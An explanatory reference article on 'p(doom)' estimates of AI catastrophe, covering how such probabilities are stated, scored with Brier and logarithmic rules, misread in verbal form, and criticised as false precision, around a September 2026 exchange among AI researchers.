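# Probability Statements and Expressed Confidence as Signs of Trustworthiness in AI Risk Commentary

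## What a stated probability of AI catastrophe says

P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe. The term circulated for years on internet forums and inside AI companies before it reached general news in September 2026. On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation in a post on X and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (the work of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that AI could kill all humans. "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," he wrote. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported the exchange the next morning.

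Coxon's post had drawn over 110 million views by then, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), and over 150 million a day later, according to Fortune (2026). Neither Coxon nor Samuel Marks, a second Anthropic researcher who backed him, gave a probability; Marks wrote only that extinction "could happen in the next few years". Hubinger did give a number, and it went into headlines. "More than 10 per cent" is a minimum, consistent with both 11 per cent and 90 per cent, but Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, gave it as a flat 10 per cent, while also reporting that Hubinger thinks the current risk is low.

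The figure was not unusual for the field. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, compared it with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The typical respondent put the chance of extinction or something similarly severe at 5 per cent, and at 10 per cent when the question specified humans losing control of advanced AI. But the audience was new. Axios wrote that inside a lab, a p(doom) of 10 per cent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology with no precedent. People outside compared it to the odds they would accept from an aircraft or a drug, and some critics saw it as either a gaffe or fear marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing.

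### From forum shorthand to public ritual

The suspicion that p(doom) estimates are marketing dates back to the term's earliest known use, a May 2009 comment by the programmer Tim Tyler on LessWrong, a forum for people who want to reason more accurately. Tyler, a sceptic, wondered why people had overestimated p(doom) so consistently, and suggested attention-seeking and good marketing as possible answers. Few uses of the term are known from after 2010 until late 2021, when the alignment researcher Rohin Shah used it in a published conversation. It became popular in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, began to warn about AI in public. By 2024, people at Bay Area dinner parties were opening conversations with "What's your p(doom)?", and an Australian rock band had named its record label after the term.

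People in those circles use the term partly to sort others. According to *In partial defence of p(doom)*, a forum post, an AI company employee who answers "less than 1 per cent" has probably not encountered the arguments, so the conversation should start with them. An employee who answers "80 per cent" needs no persuading, so the conversation can move on to what a person in that job ought to do. The post concedes that the number is not very useful between two people who already know the basics. King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, objected that the shorthand lumps together quite different questions, such as whether language models can reach human-level intelligence and whether a superintelligence would be hard to align. After the habit had gone mainstream, the economist and columnist Tim Harford, in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), called it a "ritual exchange" and doubted that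 it is a good way to start a serious conversation.

Stated probabilities of AI catastrophe cover almost the whole range from zero to 100 per cent. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), which reports a survey of 111 AI experts, opens by citing Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of 99 per cent and Yann LeCun's of effectively zero. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, collected a similar range in the week of Hubinger's post. The table gives the date, outcome and time span for some of the best-known statements, where reported.

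| Speaker | Figure | Date | Outcome | Time span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99% to 99.999999%, varying by report | various | existential catastrophe | 100 years, in one version |
| Paul Christiano, alignment researcher | 50% | April 2023 | humanity irreversibly spoils its future | within 10 years of building powerful AI |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | 25% | September 2025 | things go "really, really badly" | none reported |
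| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate | 10–20% | August 2026 | human extinction | none reported |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | above 10% | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | 10 years |
| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | below 0.01% | April 2024 | AI wipes out humanity | none reported |

Figures in a single row can differ in important ways. In June 2024 Hinton gave both more than 50 per cent, as his personal impression, and 10 to 20 per cent, after allowing for everything else, including that other informed people worry less. Yampolskiy's figures sound alike, although 99 per cent leaves humanity one chance in a hundred of avoiding catastrophe and 99.999999 per cent leaves it one in a hundred million.

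### Credence, and how to score it

All of these speakers report a credence, also called a subjective probability: how strongly a person believes something, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. A credence does not require a record of past cases. *What is "p(doom)"?*, an online explainer, uses the example of two sports teams that have never played each other. A spectator can still think team A has a 20 per cent chance of winning, which means treating 4 to 1 as fair odds against it.

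A credence is primarily a fact about the person who holds it. Judging how good someone's credences are requires a batch of their forecasts and the outcomes, which can be checked for calibration and discrimination. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. For example, about 70 per cent of the things a well-calibrated forecaster calls 70 per cent likely occur. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not.

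Calibration is separate from the ability to distinguish cases where an event will happen from cases where it won't. Suppose rain falls on 30 days out of 100, and a forecaster says "30 per cent" every morning. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. A second forecaster says "40 per cent" before every wet day and "20 per cent" before every dry one. This forecaster is badly calibrated, since it always rains after a 40 and never after a 20, but anyone who notices the pattern can tell which days will be wet.

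Scoring rules combine calibration and discrimination in one number. The Brier score is the squared difference between forecast and outcome, averaged over all forecasts. If *p* is the stated probability, the score for one forecast is (1 − *p*)² when the event happens and *p*² when it does not, so lower is better. Over the hundred days, the forecaster who always says 30% averages 0.21 and the miscalibrated rival averages 0.136, so the rival's better discrimination more than makes up for poor calibration. The logarithmic score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, and lower is again better.

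Here are both scores for three forecasts that an event will happen, first when the forecaster turns out right and then when the forecaster turns out wrong:

| Forecast | Brier, right | Brier, wrong | Logarithmic, right | Logarithmic, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |

Raising a forecast from 90 to 99 per cent improves the score very little if the event happens, because the penalty at 90 per cent is already small. If the event does not happen, the Brier score gets somewhat worse and the logarithmic score doubles. The Brier score for a single forecast cannot exceed 1, but the logarithmic score has no upper limit. It is 9.2 for a wrong forecast of 99.99 per cent and infinite for one of 100 per cent.

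The Brier and logarithmic scores don't reward timidity, because under either rule people get the best expected score by announcing exactly what they believe. If someone's real credence is *q* and they announce *p*, their expected Brier penalty is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which rearranges to (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The announcement affects only the first term, which is zero only when *p* equals *q*. If the only choice is between announcing 90 and 99 per cent, 99 gives the better expected score under the logarithmic rule for anyone whose real credence is above about 96 per cent, and under the Brier rule for anyone above 94.5 per cent.

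P(doom) estimates are hard to score because it is hard to get an outcome to score them against. The usual method is to set a deadline and wait, which Harford calls "not wholly satisfactory" when the prediction is that everyone will die. Survival would not settle much either. Suppose that in September 2026 one person gave extinction within ten years a probability of 10 per cent, another gave it 0.01 per cent, and in 2036 everybody is still alive. The first person had given that result a probability of 90 per cent and the second 99.99 per cent, so it favours the second person's estimate by a ratio of about 1.11 to 1. That is very weak evidence, much weaker than most people would feel it was.

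### Precision, near-certainty and confidence in an estimate

A listener with no score to consult has only the statement to go on, and can easily hear one quality in it and assume another. Precision is how finely the speaker states the number, such as "12 per cent" rather than "about 10" or "unlikely". Near-certainty means the number is close to 0 or 100 per cent. Confidence in an estimate is how solid the speaker thinks its basis is, whether the number is high or low.

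*My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, a 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, states its estimate to two decimal places. The writer lists 11 claims, any one of which would defeat the case for doom if true, assigns a probability to each, and multiplies through to reach 42.22 per cent. The writer then averages this figure with 0.88 per cent, the probability that the median superforecaster (someone with a top record in short-range prediction tournaments) gave to an AI catastrophe by 2050. Giving the superforecaster figure 60 per cent of the weight produces 17.42. The writer calls that weight "largely arbitrary" and is "not especially confident" in the result. With the 80 per cent weight the writer had used a year earlier, the same calculation gives 9.15. The arithmetic is correct, but the choice of weight is a judgement that moves the answer by about eight points. The decimals also barely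 affect the forecast's score, since rounding to 17 would change the logarithmic penalty from 1.75 to 1.77 if the catastrophe came.

LeCun is nearly certain that AI won't cause a catastrophe, but he doesn't give a precise probability. His 2024 figure was only an upper bound, and more recently, in Scribner, he makes a comparison, calling AI doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". He also says there that any guess on the subject is a wild one, so he doesn't claim a strong basis for his own. Near the ends of the scale, near-certainty is easy to mistake for precision, because a number like 99.99% takes four digits to write. Yampolskiy uses those digits to show how close his estimate is to 100%, and the same estimate written as "one chance in ten thousand of survival" is a round number.

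A probability can have a solid basis without being precise or extreme. A meteorologist who says "about a one in three chance of rain tomorrow" is giving a rough number from the middle of the scale, based on thousands of comparable days. The published odds of winning a lottery jackpot are precise, extreme and well founded. Hinton's 10 to 20 per cent has none of these qualities, since it is a broad range far from either end of the scale, and Hinton told CNN in August 2026 that people who estimate such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling".

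Neither scoring rule measures what a forecast is based on. Someone who says 50 per cent about a fair coin and someone who says 50 per cent out of complete ignorance will get the same score. The difference shows in how easily their estimates change. Someone with good reason to think a coin is fair should not change their estimate after a few heads in a row. The essay's estimate rose from 3.38 to 17.42 per cent in a year, and the writer attributes most of the rise to a change of method and only a modest part to new evidence.

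Readers of Hubinger's post faced the same ambiguity. An AI researcher could take "more than 10 per cent" as an admission that nobody knows enough to go lower, while someone used to aircraft safety figures could take it as a measured failure rate. A listener can't tell from the percentage alone which is meant. People who argue about AI risk disagree on whether putting a probability on AI catastrophe shows calibrated responsibility or false precision. They also disagree on whether near-certainty, whether of doom or of safety, should itself lower a listener's trust in the person who expresses it.

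## The case for stating a number

People who want commentators to state a probability often begin with cases where readers misunderstood an expert's verbal estimate. The best known is the Bay of Pigs. Early in 1961 President Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, to evaluate a CIA plan to land Cuban exiles in Cuba and overthrow Fidel Castro. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) reports that the Chiefs privately agreed the chance of success was about 30 per cent. Their memorandum gave no figure, only the phrase "a fair chance of ultimate success", which Kennedy read as favourable odds. Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the memorandum, said afterwards that his committee had expected people to understand "not too good". The invasion failed, and in 1977 Gray was still troubled that he had not insisted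 on figures.

The misreading is easy to reproduce. When the forecasting company Good Judgment asked workshop participants what "a fair chance" meant, their answers ranged from 15 to 75 per cent, according to *Vague verbiage in forecasting*. The median was 60, twice the Chiefs' figure of 30.

Clearer wording would have helped Kennedy, however, only if the Chiefs had been willing to pass on bad news about another agency's plan. According to *Kennedy and the Bay of Pigs* (Bates and Rosenbloom, 1998), the phrase described an earlier version of the plan, with a landing at the city of Trinidad. The Chiefs also toned down the doubts of Gray's committee, because they saw the operation as the CIA's business. Officers who later inspected the exiles' training camp put the odds against surprising Castro at about 85 to 15 and reported that the invasion would fail without surprise, so the chance of success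 was at most about 15 per cent. In their next report to Kennedy, the Chiefs still expected initial success.

Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, had run into a worse version of the problem ten years earlier. In March 1951 his office told the government that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's satellites was "a serious possibility". A State Department official asked what odds that meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour, which startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the sentence what odds they had meant. Their figures ranged from 20 to 80 per cent, as he recalled in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*.

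In 2011, the CIA told President Obama there was a "strong possibility" that Osama bin Laden was living in Abbottabad, Pakistan. When Obama pressed for specifics, the agency's deputy director, Michael Morell, said 60 per cent and another official said 95 (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2015, *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting*). Asked to explain the gap, Morell said that the CIA's mistakes about Iraqi weapons had made him warier of circumstantial evidence. This was useful information that the phrase "strong possibility" had left out. Obama, however, wondered whether the numbers "disguised uncertainty".

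### How readers interpret probability words

Psychologists have measured how differently people read such phrases. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, gave 223 volunteers 13 sentences based on the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. The IPCC attaches a numerical range to each of its probability phrases. The volunteers estimated the probability that each sentence was meant to convey. One group had no guidance, another could open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time, and two more saw a numerical range beside each phrase. The table shows the median answers.

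| Phrase | IPCC's meaning | Median reading, words alone in the sentence | Median reading, range beside the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without numbers in the sentence, the typical reader did not distinguish between "unlikely" and "very unlikely". A quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70 per cent. Access to the table of definitions helped only slightly. Putting the range in the sentence cut the share of readings outside the IPCC's definitions from 53 to 41 per cent. Budescu's team later repeated the study with over 11,000 people in 24 countries and, as Fordham University reported, found that readers again interpreted the terms as closer to the middle of the scale. In the repeated study, 27 per cent of readings matched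 the IPCC's meaning with words alone and 40 per cent with numbers added, according to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*.

Numbers help, but less than their advocates might hope. At least half of the people who could see a range below 10 per cent still answered 17 per cent or more. One of the researchers thought that people let their own opinions affect their reading, and listeners with firm views on AI could easily do the same.

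The usual vocabulary also makes alarming probabilities of AI extinction sound reassuring. Kent drew up a chart that tied five phrases to ranges of odds, and on it "almost certainly not" covers 7 per cent, give or take about 5. A commentator who followed the chart would describe a 10 per cent chance of human extinction as "almost certainly not". Kent himself noted that "unlikely" sounds far too dismissive for a 30 per cent chance of something important. That word would also cover both a 10 per cent chance and Yann LeCun's "below 0.01%", which differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

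However, a percentage does not define the event it refers to. Budescu and colleagues advised writers to define an event as precisely as they can before giving its probability, but few people who quote a p(doom) do that.

### Exposure to correction

Vague wording also protects the person who uses it. Kent complained that analysts use phrases like "serious possibility" because these seem to have a definite meaning but relieve the writer of responsibility. An analyst who calls an attack a "serious possibility" can defend that judgment whether or not the attack happens. Anyone who says "65 per cent" gives up that protection, at least over many forecasts.

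The psychologist Philip Tetlock has done the most to put this into practice. He ran the Good Judgment Project with Barbara Mellers and others, recruiting thousands of volunteers for forecasting tournaments that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. The volunteers gave probabilities for over 500 events, most of them one-off, such as the outcome of Russia's 2012 presidential election, and the organisers computed Brier scores. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, report that the best behavioural predictor of accuracy was how often people revised their forecasts. Friedman and colleagues analysed 888,328 of the project's forecasts and found that rounding the numbers to match common verbal categories made them less accurate.

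A product manager at Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from the public, gives an example of a forecast that was usefully revised. On December 15, 2021, the site's users gave a 34 per cent chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. They raised it to 45 per cent by January 28 and 70 per cent on February 11. Russia invaded on February 24. In the same weeks, President Biden called an invasion a "distinct possibility", and an Al Jazeera headline ruled it out. The three Metaculus forecasts have Brier scores of 0.44, 0.30 and 0.09, so anyone can see how wrong the crowd was and how fast it improved. Biden's phrase can't be scored this way because it doesn't give a probability. An employee of the site chose this example after the fact, and it shows only that such a record is possible.

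Accountability works much less well for extinction, for reasons beyond the long wait for an answer. Nobody will be around to score a forecast of extinction that comes true. The only Brier penalty anyone can record is the one for survival, *p*², which is smallest when the stated probability *p* is zero, whatever the speaker believes. The Brier score normally rewards honesty, but here a commentator who cares only about reputation does best by saying "zero". Other rare disasters don't have this problem. The Early Warning Project's *When It Comes to Forecasting, Put a Number On It* defends numerical forecasts of mass atrocities while conceding that the true probabilities are unknowable, but those forecasts can be scored because atrocities leave witnesses and recur.

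The Metaculus employee's answer is to score people on their forecasts of intermediate events. If someone is repeatedly surprised by the pace of AI progress, listeners have a reason to discount that person's view that AI is all hype. This is sensible, but intermediate events can test two views against each other only where the views lead to different forecasts. Two people could make the same forecasts for every AI milestone of the next five years, and so get the same scores, but still give extinction probabilities of 0.1 and 10 per cent because they disagree about whether people could keep control of a very capable system.

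Critics can also check a set of numbers for consistency before any outcome is known. If someone gives extinction a 20 per cent chance within ten years and a 10 per cent chance by 2100, the figures are inconsistent. The period to 2100 includes the next ten years, so the second figure must be at least 20 per cent.

The Metaculus employee's illustration contains a subtler error of this kind. An imagined sceptic puts the chance of AI extinction at one in a million. The sceptic also sees a 1 per cent chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day, and would raise the extinction estimate to one in a thousand if that happened. These figures are inconsistent, because the chance that the attack happens and extinction follows is 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the sceptic's total. The sceptic has to raise the total, lower the probability of the attack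 or raise the extinction estimate by less if the attack happens. Nobody could have found the mistake if the sceptic had said "negligible", "unlikely" and "more concerned" instead of giving numbers.

Such a check is easy to pass, since estimates of 0.01 per cent and 99 per cent can each belong to a consistent set. Estimates that seem to contradict each other may also be consistent. Hinton's two figures from June 2024, for example, answered different questions, because only the lower one took other people's views into account.

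### Acting without a number

Someone who declines to give a probability of AI catastrophe still has to decide what to do about it. A rule for AI companies might cost society 1 unit and halve the risk of a catastrophe costing 1,000. The rule pays for itself if the probability of the catastrophe is above 0.2 per cent, since half of 0.2 per cent of 1,000 is 1. A minister who accepts those figures but rejects the rule as too expensive is acting as if the probability were below 0.2 per cent, even without stating one.

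The Metaculus employee makes a similar point against the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose essay argues that estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would increase the risk, and that some policies make sense across a range of estimates. The employee asks how much the risk would increase and what the range is.

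This argument is right about decision makers, but a decision shows only whether someone's probability is above or below a threshold, and the threshold depends on how bad the person thinks the outcome would be. If the catastrophe costs 100,000 units, as it might for someone who counts future generations, the threshold in the example falls from 0.2 to 0.002 per cent. The minister might also reject the rule because they doubt it would work. And a commentator who isn't deciding anything can hold a vague opinion without acting on it.

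The blogger Scott Alexander, in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024), argues that even a vague opinion is best stated as a number. If an expert told the space agencies that a Mars landing by 2050 was "very unlikely", they would have to ask whether that meant as unlikely as reaching Pluto by then or as unlikely as reaching the Andromeda galaxy. They would not have to ask if the expert had said "about 5 per cent". To people who object that nobody knows enough about AI to give a figure, Alexander replies that a probability describes the balance between outcomes, not how much the speaker knows. People already talk this way without numbers. They answer "no" both when asked whether vaccines cause autism and when asked whether drinking monkey blood does, although scientists have studied only the first question. A listener who cares about the evidence behind an answer can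 ask for it.

Alexander accepts that people hold probabilities about AI less firmly than probabilities about elections. He argues that someone with no knowledge should say 50 per cent, and that people who find this absurd thereby show they know something, for instance that most technologies haven't destroyed the world. The 50 per cent figure is doubtful because it depends on dividing the future into two outcomes, "AI destroys the world" and "it doesn't". Someone equally ignorant about three outcomes (destruction, lesser harm and no harm) would say 33 per cent. But Alexander's case doesn't depend on the figure, because nobody in this debate is completely ignorant.

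Alexander's best evidence is harder to apply to AI. Samotsvety, a forecasting team with an excellent record, might give a president a 17 per cent chance of impeachment. Alexander points out that this number is special in ways that 38 per cent wouldn't be. The team is well calibrated, other good forecasters would land close to the same figure, it changes sensibly with the news, and an oil trader who relied on it would do better over the years. For AI extinction, no one has a set of past cases to show calibration or profit, and well-informed people disagree widely. A p(doom) can still change sensibly with the news, which makes it a clear report of what someone thinks, but it lacks the authority of Samotsvety's 17 per cent.

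Kent disliked vague language, but he allowed an exception that Alexander does not. He reserved the word "possible", used on its own, for important events whose chances analysts could not estimate, so that readers would plan for them even without odds. He wrote that this exception was hard to use in practice, because when analysts said that something was impossible to estimate, officials threatened to take the question to people who knew far less about it.

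## The case that the number is false precision

Kent kept the bare word "possible" for important events whose chances nobody could estimate. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think human extinction by AI is such an event. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they imagine announcing an 80 per cent probability that aliens will land on Earth within ten years. Readers would ask to see the evidence. Most percentages people meet come from some method, so people trust a percentage more than a phrase, even when it is a guess.

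They insist on evidence for a political reason. Unlike someone who publishes odds for the Kentucky Derby, a government that limits what people may do because of a forecast owes them an explanation, which it cannot give unless the forecaster can explain the figure. They give the example of restricting the open release of AI models, which would place a considerable burden on some companies and users to address a speculative risk.

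### Where a probability could come from

A forecaster can justify a probability by counting past cases. An insurer, for example, estimates a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers. Those drivers are the reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate how likely a new event is. Grouping drivers differently might move the estimate by about 20 per cent, which an insurer can tolerate. Political events are harder to classify, but Tetlock has argued that even unusual ones have comparable precedents. No country had left the euro by 2015, but a Greek exit could still count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency.

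People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as reference classes for extinction by AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these is evidence about whether people will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They concede that uniqueness is a matter of degree, so "none" is a little too strong. The worse problem is that the estimate depends largely on which class the forecaster picks. No past invention has caused human extinction, but extinction is common among species that met a more capable competitor.

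A good theory can make up for missing cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that ended a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They can also use physics and data from nuclear weapons tests to calculate how big an impact would darken the skies long enough to ruin agriculture. AI risk has no equivalent theory, because the outcome depends on technical progress and on what governments do. Some researchers have estimated the computing power that human-level AI would need by assuming it matches the brain's. Narayanan and Kapoor find those assumptions much shakier than the astronomers', and the result wouldn't bear on loss of control anyway.

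In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to break arguments from the Lex Fridman podcast into their premises. They compared 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with 106 pessimistic ones and found that the two sides disagreed about forecasts and about what causes what, but rarely about current facts. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for instance, agree about the present state of the technology and that extinction would be unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure, which are the questions a working theory would address.

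The remaining basis for such estimates is judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor call probabilities of this sort "feelings dressed up as numbers". They read the reasons forecasters gave in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a months-long exercise in 2022 in which estimates of AI extinction differed more than a hundredfold. They found no quantitative models of how powerful AI would turn out badly, only the kind of speculation anyone might offer, such as that an AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster and kill everyone by accident. Experts express such fears as numbers, which policymakers turn back into fears because most of them have no feel for very small probabilities.

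Stating a guess as a percentage lets people compare it with percentages of a quite different kind. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) notes that Scott Alexander has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at between one in five and one in three, which makes it more likely than Marco Rubio winning the Republican nomination in 2028. Pinker, a sceptic, means the comparison to sound absurd. But the percentages alone don't show that the Rubio figure, unlike Alexander's, comes from a prediction market, where traders lose money if they are wrong and everyone will know the answer in 2028.

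### Keynes, Knight and Popper

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight separated risk, where people can measure the odds, from uncertainty, where the situation is too unusual for them to group it with others and count. His fellow economist John Maynard Keynes argued in *A Treatise on Probability*, published the same year, that some probabilities have no numerical value. In a 1937 article, Keynes wrote that "we simply do not know" about matters such as the prospect of a European war or the price of copper twenty years ahead.

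The philosopher Frank Ramsey had already answered Keynes in 1926. Ramsey held that anyone's degree of belief can be measured, at least roughly, by the odds at which they would bet, and the modern idea of a credence comes from this. Ramsey and Keynes can both be right about AI, because a person may be willing to bet at 9 to 1 and still have no basis for those odds that would persuade anyone else. In the same 1937 article, Keynes also observed that people have to act despite their ignorance, and so behave as if they had done the calculation.

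Karl Popper's objection is more radical. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) he argued that the growth of knowledge shapes history and that nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will later know, so nobody can predict the course of history that way either. The physicist David Deutsch extends this to probabilities in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He thinks the future of civilisation depends on knowledge that nobody has created yet, so people can't list the possible outcomes, let alone give odds on them. On this view a p(doom) is prophecy, because whether humans keep control of a superintelligent AI may depend on a technique that nobody has invented yet.

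Taken strictly, Popper's objection would also rule out reasonable forecasts. Nobody can describe an invention before making it, but people can bet sensibly on whether someone will make it. For decades engineers predicted how many transistors would fit on a chip without knowing the inventions that would get them there. They could do this because they had a long series of past chips to go on. There is no such series for controlling systems more intelligent than people, so in practice Popper's objection amounts to the problem of the missing reference class.

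The objection also applies to optimists. One of LeCun's premises in the podcast study is that countermeasures have always followed technological breakthroughs, from which he infers that they will again. That is a prediction about knowledge nobody has yet. According to Fortune, Geoffrey Hinton has compared forecasting AI to driving in fog. He said people can see clearly for a year or two, but "10 years out, we have no ...", and Evan Hubinger's estimate covers a ten-year period.

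### Catching a forecaster who exaggerates

A forecaster with no past cases or theory to base a probability on could still point to a good record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that such a record doesn't support an extinction estimate, because no one can tell from it whether the forecaster exaggerates small risks.

Two forecasters, F and G, answer different sets of questions. In each set the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both forecasters know all of them. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that G reports 1 per cent for anything less likely than that, even a one-in-a-million event. Each would have to answer on the order of a hundred million questions under the logarithmic score, or a trillion under the Brier score, before there was a 95 per cent chance that F, the better forecaster, had the better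 average score.

G's floor, ε, is 0.01 here. Only a fraction ε of the questions have true probabilities below the floor, and on those F's expected advantage is of order ε under the logarithmic score and ε² under the Brier score. Averaged over all the questions, the advantage shrinks to order ε² and ε³, or one in ten thousand and one in a million. Luck affects scores much more than this. They put the variance of a single score at about 0.1, so the average of *N* scores has a standard deviation of √(0.1/*N*). For that to be smaller than F's advantage, *N* has to be of order 1/ε⁴ for the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score, which gives the hundred million and the trillion. They conclude that systematic exaggeration of tail risks (very unlikely events with very large consequences) is "empirically undetectable".

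The argument is sound on its own terms, and even generous, since filling in the constants it leaves out raises the logarithmic figure to about two billion. But nearly all the luck comes from the 99 per cent of questions on which F and G would have given the same answer, and it affects the comparison only because F and G are answering different questions. Forecasters in a tournament usually answer the same questions. If F and G did too, they would get identical scores on every question above 1 per cent, and the luck on those questions would cancel.

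The calculation for that case is original to this reference. It assumes a question whose true probability *p* is below ε, for which F gives *p* and G gives ε.

- If the event does not happen, which has probability 1 − *p*, G's logarithmic penalty is larger than F's by ln[(1 − *p*)/(1 − ε)], or about ε − *p*.
- If the event does happen, which has probability *p*, F's penalty is larger than G's by ln(ε/*p*).

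F usually gains a little but occasionally loses a lot. If the true probability is 0.5 per cent, F gains 0.005 when nothing happens and loses 0.69 when something does, for an expected gain of about 0.0015. Averaged over all values of *p* from 0 to ε, F's expected gain is about ε/4, or 0.0025 per question. The average squared difference is also about ε/4, so the standard deviation is √0.0025, or 0.05. F's average lead over *N* questions therefore has a standard error of 0.05/√*N*. For a 95 per cent chance that F is ahead, the expected lead must be 1.645 standard errors. That requires √*N* = 1.645 × 0.05/0.0025, or about 33, so *N* is about 1,100. In a mixed set, only one question in a hundred falls below the floor, so the set would need about 110,000 questions.

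For the Brier score, F's expected gain per question below the floor is ε²/3, with a standard deviation of about √(ε³/3). The same steps give about 800 such questions, or 80,000 mixed ones.

| Questions F and G answer | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different ones, as Narayanan and Kapoor assume | about 100 million | about 1 trillion |
| The same ones, with true probabilities from 0 to 100% | about 110,000 | about 80,000 |
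| The same ones, all with true probabilities below 1% | about 1,100 | about 800 |

The paired figures rely on a normal approximation that is slightly optimistic here, since only five or six of the 1,100 unlikely events would happen. Correcting for this raises the figures by roughly a quarter. They also assume that both forecasters know the true probabilities. Real forecasters make mistakes on ordinary questions too, which would bring back much of the noise in a mixed set. The bottom row is less affected, and the relevant questions are easy to find because they are the ones to which G answers "1 per cent".

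Larger exaggerations are easier to catch. Narayanan and Kapoor worry about a forecaster who gives a 1 per cent chance to events with a one-in-a-million chance. If 300 independent events each had a 1 per cent chance, about three would happen on average, and the probability of none happening would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. A forecaster who gave 1 per cent to each of 300 such events and saw none occur would already seem to be exaggerating. It is reasonable to ask about a few hundred unlikely events, given how many countries could have a coup in any month.

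So exaggeration of small risks is detectable in principle, and their stronger claim is wrong. But their objection that forecasting skill may not transfer from one subject to another still holds. If someone with an excellent record on elections predicted that aliens would land within a year, nobody would revise their opinion about aliens. Likewise, a forecaster could pass the test on a thousand coups and epidemics and still exaggerate the danger from AI.

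They suspect that people exaggerate the risk. People who believe AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and then work among others who share that belief. In the AI safety community, they write, a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment. Forecasting as a hobby overlaps with effective altruism, a movement that worries a lot about extinction. Averaging many forecasts doesn't help if they are all biased in the same direction. Because the outcomes won't be known for a long time, the tournament rewarded participants for predicting one another's estimates, but they object that once the estimates are public, later forecasters can stay close to them.

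Their last reason concerns incentives. A forecaster who says zero and turns out wrong gets an infinite penalty under logarithmic scoring, so they think someone with a wide range of estimates should report the higher end. That penalty could not be applied to a forecast about extinction, because nobody would be left to score it. They acknowledge in a footnote that the scoring rules strictly reward reporting the mean of the range. The mean can be far above the median. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the true chance of a disaster is one in a million, one in ten thousand or one in ten. The median is 0.01 per cent and the mean is 3.3 per cent. Reporting the mean isn't a bias, because 3.3 per cent is the correct probability for anyone who holds those views. But almost all of that figure comes from the "one in ten", which may be the estimate with the least support.

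### The critics of September 2026

Hubinger's "more than 10 per cent" gave these objections a much larger audience. The day after the post, the BBC asked Hinton about the figure. The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton's AI warning* (2026) quotes his reply: "A 10% chance seems not an unreasonable estimate to me." He added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate.

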